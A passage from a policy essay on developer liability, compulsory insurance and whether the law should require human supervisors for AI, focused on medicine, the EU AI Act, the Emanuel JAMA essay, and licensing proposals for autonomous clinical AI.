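The redesign would reduce the developer's liability for remaining errors from $1,000 to $500, but the supervisor would have to begin a $300 review, so the total saving before the cost of the redesign would be only $200. A developer that ignored the supervisor's costs might still spend $350 on the redesign, raising the total cost by $150. Residual liability can encourage developers to create work for supervisors even when improving the AI, or leaving it unsupervised, would be cheaper overall. A deployer with bargaining power could prevent this by demanding a lower price for a system that needs review.

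Legislators or courts could also limit the negligence defence. A developer might have to show that supervisors, under ordinary working conditions, catch enough errors to justify the cost of review, so it could not avoid liability by adding an approval button that people press hundreds of times a day. The deployer should have to show that it gave supervisors the time and authority that the design requires.

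### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance addresses the risk that the responsible company cannot pay. It also gives the victim someone easier to claim against, provided the law requires cover before the AI starts work and identifies the insurer. These conditions are much easier to meet for a car with a number plate than for a software agent that anyone can copy and run.

Insurance can weaken the incentive to prevent harm. If a developer pays a premium of $1,000 per task whether or not it spends $400 on safer design, it will not spend the $400. The insurer can restore the incentive by offering a discount of more than $400 to a developer that adopts the safer design. To do this well, the insurer needs data on errors and enough experience to tell safe systems from dangerous ones.

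Insurers have begun to price the risks of AI robots and robotaxis. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that the Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to sell cover for AI robots in November, with premiums about 20% above those for conventional industrial cover. The policy pays for repairs, injuries to third parties, property damage and replacement workers or robots. Allianz Partners will provide fleet and product liability insurance for Waymo's launches in London and Munich.

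Lemonade, an American insurer, charges Tesla drivers about 50% less per mile when Full Self-Driving is on. Tesla has sold this system to private owners as one the driver must supervise, so the discount suggests that Lemonade expects fewer or cheaper claims from some supervised driving. The discount is weaker evidence than a crash study because drivers may use the system on safer roads, and Lemonade may accept a lower profit to attract customers.

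PYMNTS notes that standard motor, property and liability policies do not usually cover some of the risks of self-driving cars and robots. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business that uses an AI agent could therefore lose cover for the agent's mistakes if its insurer adds one of these exclusions when the business renews its general liability policy.

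A legal duty to insure also does little if the minimum is too low. PYMNTS counts 38 American states with rules on liability insurance for autonomous vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. California's minimum would have covered less than 4% of the $129 million in compensatory damages in *Benavides*, and Arkansas's less than 1%. A company as large as Alphabet could pay the difference, but a start-up with the same minimum might not be able to.

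## Should the law require a human supervisor where AI alone does better?

Under liability and insurance, a deployer that will pay for the resulting harm is free to do without a supervisor. Legislators can instead require one. That requirement protects people when supervisors prevent more harm than they cause, but it increases harm when the AI does better alone.

### What the law requires now

The EU has the broadest requirement. Article 14 of its AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include many used in medicine, hiring, credit and policing. The developer must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Those people must be able to:

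- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

Article 14 requires human oversight to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of its use. A person can have the power to halt a system and reverse its outputs without checking each output first. The article expressly requires a check before action only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two competent people must separately confirm the match, although EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A high-risk system that acted within set limits while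 someone monitored it might therefore comply, even if nobody approved its individual actions.

Article 26 adds duties for deployers, who must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the authorities.

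Neither article sets a minimum share of AI errors that the supervisor must catch or tells the deployer to measure that share. A hospital could appoint a well-trained doctor with full authority who still misses most of the errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on developers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Knowing about automation bias is unlikely to be enough, since wrong advice misled even doctors who had received AI training.

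None of these duties applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit assessment. For AI covered by existing product laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The later date covers AI in medical devices.

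The United States has no general equivalent. States are considering more than 250 bills on medical AI and related matters, according to Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Among the laws already passed, Utah's allows AI to prescribe some drugs, while California's prohibits insurers from using AI to deny coverage. Regulators have also accepted full delegation to AI for some narrow tasks, including screening for diabetic eye disease and, in Germany, driving in approved areas.

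### The case against a blanket requirement

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and co-authors Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in it that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors will, whether or not the doctors use AI. Their claim covers only cognitive work, which excludes surgery and childbirth.

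Their first premise is that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at five tasks: gathering information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. The table gives some of their evidence, as reported in Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

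| Task | Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Favourable ratings for drawing out the patient's complaint | 97% | 50% |
| Gathering information | Favourable ratings for reviewing symptoms across the body | 88% | 35% |
| Diagnosis | Correct diagnosis ranked first | 60% | 15.9% |
| Prescribing | Appropriate treatment | 90% | 37% |

The diagnosis figures compare OpenAI's o3 model on 377 complex cases with 20 doctors on 302 of them. The other figures come from 159 simulated consultations with Google's AMIE. The essay cites Microsoft's MAI-DxO and the small insulin trial, among other studies, for choosing tests and managing chronic disease. The premise is well supported for written and simulated cases, but of the studies named here, only the insulin trial followed real patients, and its AI applied a protocol that a clinician had prescribed.

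The second premise is that the gap will widen, because AI is improving quickly while doctors who rely on it may lose skill. AI's progress is not in doubt, but there is still little evidence of lasting skill loss.

The third premise, which matters most for supervision, is that adding a person makes the results worse when AI alone is consistently better than people alone. The essay cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, the trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% and doctors using it scored 76%, and a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies, which found that doctors with AI did not outperform AI alone.

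Emanuel and colleagues explain the loss partly by algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that about 75% of studies of this tendency found it, and that it is strongest among experts. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel added that the better the AI becomes, the more likely a doctor's correction is to be a mistake. This agrees with the error formula, since the fewer errors the AI makes, the fewer false overrides it takes for a supervisor to do more harm than good.

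The review of 52 studies supports a weaker conclusion than the essay draws. A team that does no better than the AI may do just as well, and a supervisor who changes nothing wastes money but doesn't harm patients. A doctor who distrusts the AI (algorithm aversion) adds errors, while one who trusts it too readily (automation bias) adds few but also catches few. The evidence so far does not show which of these opposing tendencies will dominate in a given clinic. Average scores also don't measure how serious each error is.

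Emanuel and colleagues concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations and that models still behave unpredictably in tests designed to trip them up. They also acknowledge that a few recent studies found doctors as good as AI or better, including at diagnosing intermittent atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that comes and goes) and cases with unusual features. They exempt radiology, where they think doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

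The essay dismisses a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but epocrates points out that newer models have also replaced the models used in the essay's own evidence. Two of the four co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an online clinic, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

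Sumant Ranji, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, observes in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that doing better at measurable steps of care does not always make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial tested clinicians with AI, so it provides little evidence about AI alone, but it shows why a diagnostic score is not enough to determine whether patients would be better off.

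Emanuel accepts the need for trials with real patients and blames their scarcity on missing rules for approval, liability and payment. A law requiring a doctor to approve every decision would make the problem worse, because nobody could then run the trial that might justify an exception. Hospitals could partly test the software without changing anyone's care by recording what it would have done while a doctor treated the patient as usual, then having independent specialists judge both decisions. That would reveal the software's errors, but not how patients would have fared under its care.

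The essay predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" medical workflows by 2030. If that is right, it is a good reason not to require a supervisor for every task indefinitely, but it doesn't justify removing supervisors from tasks where nobody has yet tested the AI alone.

### False assurance from a required supervisor

Requiring a human supervisor can also make a bad system easier to adopt. Suppose a benefits office buys software that often flags honest claimants as fraudsters. Critics object, and the office replies that an official makes the final decision. If the official then approves nearly every flag, the software harms nearly as many people as it would without the official, and both the office and the software company can blame the official.

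Green (2021) examines 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argues that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, Green argues, the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about medicine in *Clinician in the loop*, published in the *BMJ*. In their example, a specialist judges a lump in a patient's thyroid to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to a needless biopsy. Rejecting it means writing a justification, reassuring the patient, and risking a lawsuit if the AI was right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues conclude that requiring a clinician's review shifts responsibility for the AI's safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and often cannot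 see how the system reached its answer.

The complaint is now common in medical journals. In *Who's really in the loop?* (*The Lancet*, 2026), Abulibdeh and colleagues call this kind of oversight more symbolic than substantive. A commentary described in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* proposes that, for oversight to work, clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical way to intervene.

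These criticisms of weak supervision do not show that AI should work alone. If the benefits official catches one false accusation in ten, removing the official leaves slightly more claimants falsely accused by the same software. Green also rejects removing the supervisor, and proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review that case through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the system. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas a bare requirement for a supervisor lets the agency comply just by appointing someone.

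### The case for requiring a person

The American Medical Association (AMA) has a standing policy that, "with few exceptions", a qualified human should be able to intervene or override the AI in medical decisions (reproduced in Tyroch, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*). That human must be a licensed doctor who could provide the same service without AI, and should step in earlier when the possible harm is greater. In June 2026 the AMA's delegates voted to seek laws requiring autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating doctor (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*).

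Other AMA statements leave more room for delegation. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026) says doctors should help define "where human oversight remains essential", which implies that in some places it is not. Under the AMA's standing policy, developers of autonomous clinical AI should also accept liability for its failures and insure against them. The AMA has an interest in protecting doctors' work and the Khoslas in replacing some of it, so their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

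One argument is that doctors notice things the software cannot. Jolene Ackerson, a former physician assistant in intensive care, recalls in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* (2026) several patients whose scans and measurements showed no change. Ackerson felt that something was wrong, acted on it, and believes that relying on the data alone would have led to a different outcome. The account doesn't include how often such instincts are wrong. Still, a person at the bedside can have information that never reaches the software. Someone reviewing each case can meet this concern only by seeing the patient or the full record, not just the AI's summary.

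*Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026), a legal article, separates three questions: whether an AI system works at all, whether it works in a particular hospital, and whether it works for a particular patient. The individual doctor is best placed to answer the third. Several of the other reasons for requiring a human supervisor concern the first two.

Testing can miss rare, severe failures. If an AI makes no fatal mistakes in 304 test cases, its true rate of fatal mistakes could still be as high as about 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 cases with no fatal mistakes. A reviewer may stop some of these failures, but people are particularly bad at spotting rare errors. Firm limits on what the AI may do, such as a maximum dose, protect patients even when the reviewer is tired.

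A flaw repeated across many users is even harder for individual reviewers to recognise. Suppose renewal software handles a million prescriptions a month for 5,000 doctors and approves the same dangerous drug combination in one case in 10,000. That makes 100 dangerous renewals a month, and only about one doctor in 50 will see one. If the doctors catch half, they protect 50 patients, but each will probably think the error was a one-off. Stopping the other 50 errors depends on doctors reporting their corrections to a central record, so that the developer can see the pattern and repair the software for everyone.

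Changes in the software or its setting also call for monitoring. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. A doctor who reviews 50 renewals a day and catches half of the errors would go from making about one correction every two days to one a day, and might not notice the change for weeks. An auditor could usually detect it by comparing about 1,100 renewals from before the update with the same number from after it. The AMA already supports auditing the AI that health insurers use to review claims, at least once a year and whenever the model, its training data or the relevant medical guidelines materially change.

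People may also want a human to explain a decision and reconsider it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives a person the right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It covers most of the high-risk uses in Annex III, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

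BEUC, which represents European consumer groups, writes in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations of AI decisions must enable people to challenge them effectively. A supervisor who approved a decision in ten seconds may be unable to give such an explanation. An appeal to someone who did not make the original decision, has time to study it and can reverse it would serve the affected person better. EU data protection law already lets people contest some fully automated decisions and ask for human intervention.

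Hospitals would also need capable doctors during a power cut or a cyberattack, as Emanuel acknowledges. That is a reason to keep doctors in practice and on call, but approving the AI's decisions on ordinary days may do little to preserve their skills.

### Licences for autonomous clinical AI

Regulators could treat a medical AI somewhat like a new doctor. *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, proposes licences for systems that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review". In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman describes how this would work in a rural clinic that has lost its doctors.

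The AI would first have to at least match the median score of recent human candidates on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and pass any relevant specialist exams. It would then work under supervision in the clinic, as new doctors do, with clinicians reviewing a set number of its cases. If it did well enough, it would receive a licence for a defined range of work in that setting. For example, it might take histories and recommend next steps but need a clinician's approval to prescribe. The licence would last one or two years, with continuing monitoring, and the AI would have to refer serious or unfamiliar cases to a person.

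A new federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, would certify the systems, and states would have to accept its decisions. Bergman's main reason for allowing autonomy is the shortage of doctors. AI that works alone can provide care beyond what existing doctors could provide with AI's help. In a clinic without a doctor, a rule requiring one may leave patients with no care, so the AI there should be compared with a long wait or drive.

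The examination is the weakest part of the proposal. Passing shows that a system knows medicine, but scores on knowledge tests predict only moderately well how often a model's advice could cause severe harm. The supervised period is more informative, but only if independent clinicians judge the cases. As in Utah's staged pilot, a high rate of agreement between the AI and its reviewers could mean that the AI was right or that both missed the same things.

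A doctor's licence covers one person, whose skills usually change slowly, but a developer can replace an AI model overnight, and the new version may make different mistakes. A licence for AI should therefore apply to a particular version in a particular setting, with new tests after any important change. Bergman considers checks at the clinic essential because a vendor's good results may not carry over to other patients.

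The idea of licensing AI has spread quickly. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) asked whether it was time to license AI, noting that the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on assessing devices that use generative AI in much the same way as doctors are assessed, according to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*. The AMA's delegates have asked for a study of licensing, although a resolution proposed to one of its sections would have had the AMA draft laws to prevent AI from being licensed independently.

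Some model bills for American states would go further. The *Clinical AI Services Act* from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, would recognise autonomous AI as a new class of healthcare provider that states could pay. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026) would license informational and autonomous systems separately and grade medical conditions by risk. It would also bar regulators from using the rules to protect the income of human professionals, which is reasonable but does not establish that a system is safe. Bergman would have the federal office test competence and let states set rules on matters such as supervision and enforcement.

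### Delegating one task at a time

Licensing is one form of a more general rule that requires human supervision of a task until the deployer shows that the AI does at least as well alone. Such a rule could apply to benefits claims or software agents as well as to medicine. But a supervisor who does more harm than good could go unnoticed unless the law also required deployers to test whether their supervisors help.

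The best evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned cases to the AI alone or to the same AI under supervision, with independent experts judging the results. Suppose 1% of supervised cases end in a serious error, and the regulator would accept up to 1.5% without supervision in return for faster or cheaper care. The trial would need roughly 6,000 patients in each group. If serious errors occurred in only one case in 10,000 and the regulator allowed the same relative increase, the trial would need more than 600,000 patients in each group. A trial can answer the question for fairly common errors, but a regulator would have to control the rarest ones with limits, incident reports and the power to suspend the system.

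The law should let an AI act without supervision only in the kinds of cases where evidence shows it does well. If an AI did well renewing blood-pressure tablets for stable patients on its own, that would not qualify it to start new prescriptions or treat pregnant women. This approach is slower than a general licence and costs more per task, but it suits the present evidence better because an AI can be far ahead of doctors at one medical task and behind them at another.

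### Human review on request

Another compromise lets the AI decide but gives anyone affected the right to ask a person to review the decision. The AMA's policy already calls for patients to be able to request an additional review by a licensed clinician. If 2% of patients ask, clinicians review one case in fifty instead of every case, and can spend much longer on each.

In *The algorithm will see you now?*, Wadley reports a study in which American adults were more likely to trust and choose medical AI when a clinician was present, when the AI performed better, or when it had FDA approval. These preferences are a good reason to offer patients a choice where a clinician is available, though they do not show that the clinician makes care safer.

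Review on request works best when the person affected can tell that something may be wrong. People who are refused a benefit or an insurance payment know about the refusal and have a reason to challenge it. A patient whom the software wrongly clears of cancer has no such warning, and neither does a patient who asks for a prescription renewal and gets it even though it is dangerous.

The law could therefore require a person for the more dangerous kind of decision and leave the rest to the AI. California's ban on using AI to deny coverage does this for insurance, where a wrong refusal can leave a patient without treatment. For prescription renewals, the greater danger is often a wrong approval, so a similar rule might let the software refer patients to a doctor by itself but require a doctor to approve renewals of the riskiest drugs. Such a rule would reduce harm only if doctors prevented more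 harm by catching dangerous renewals than they caused by stopping safe ones.
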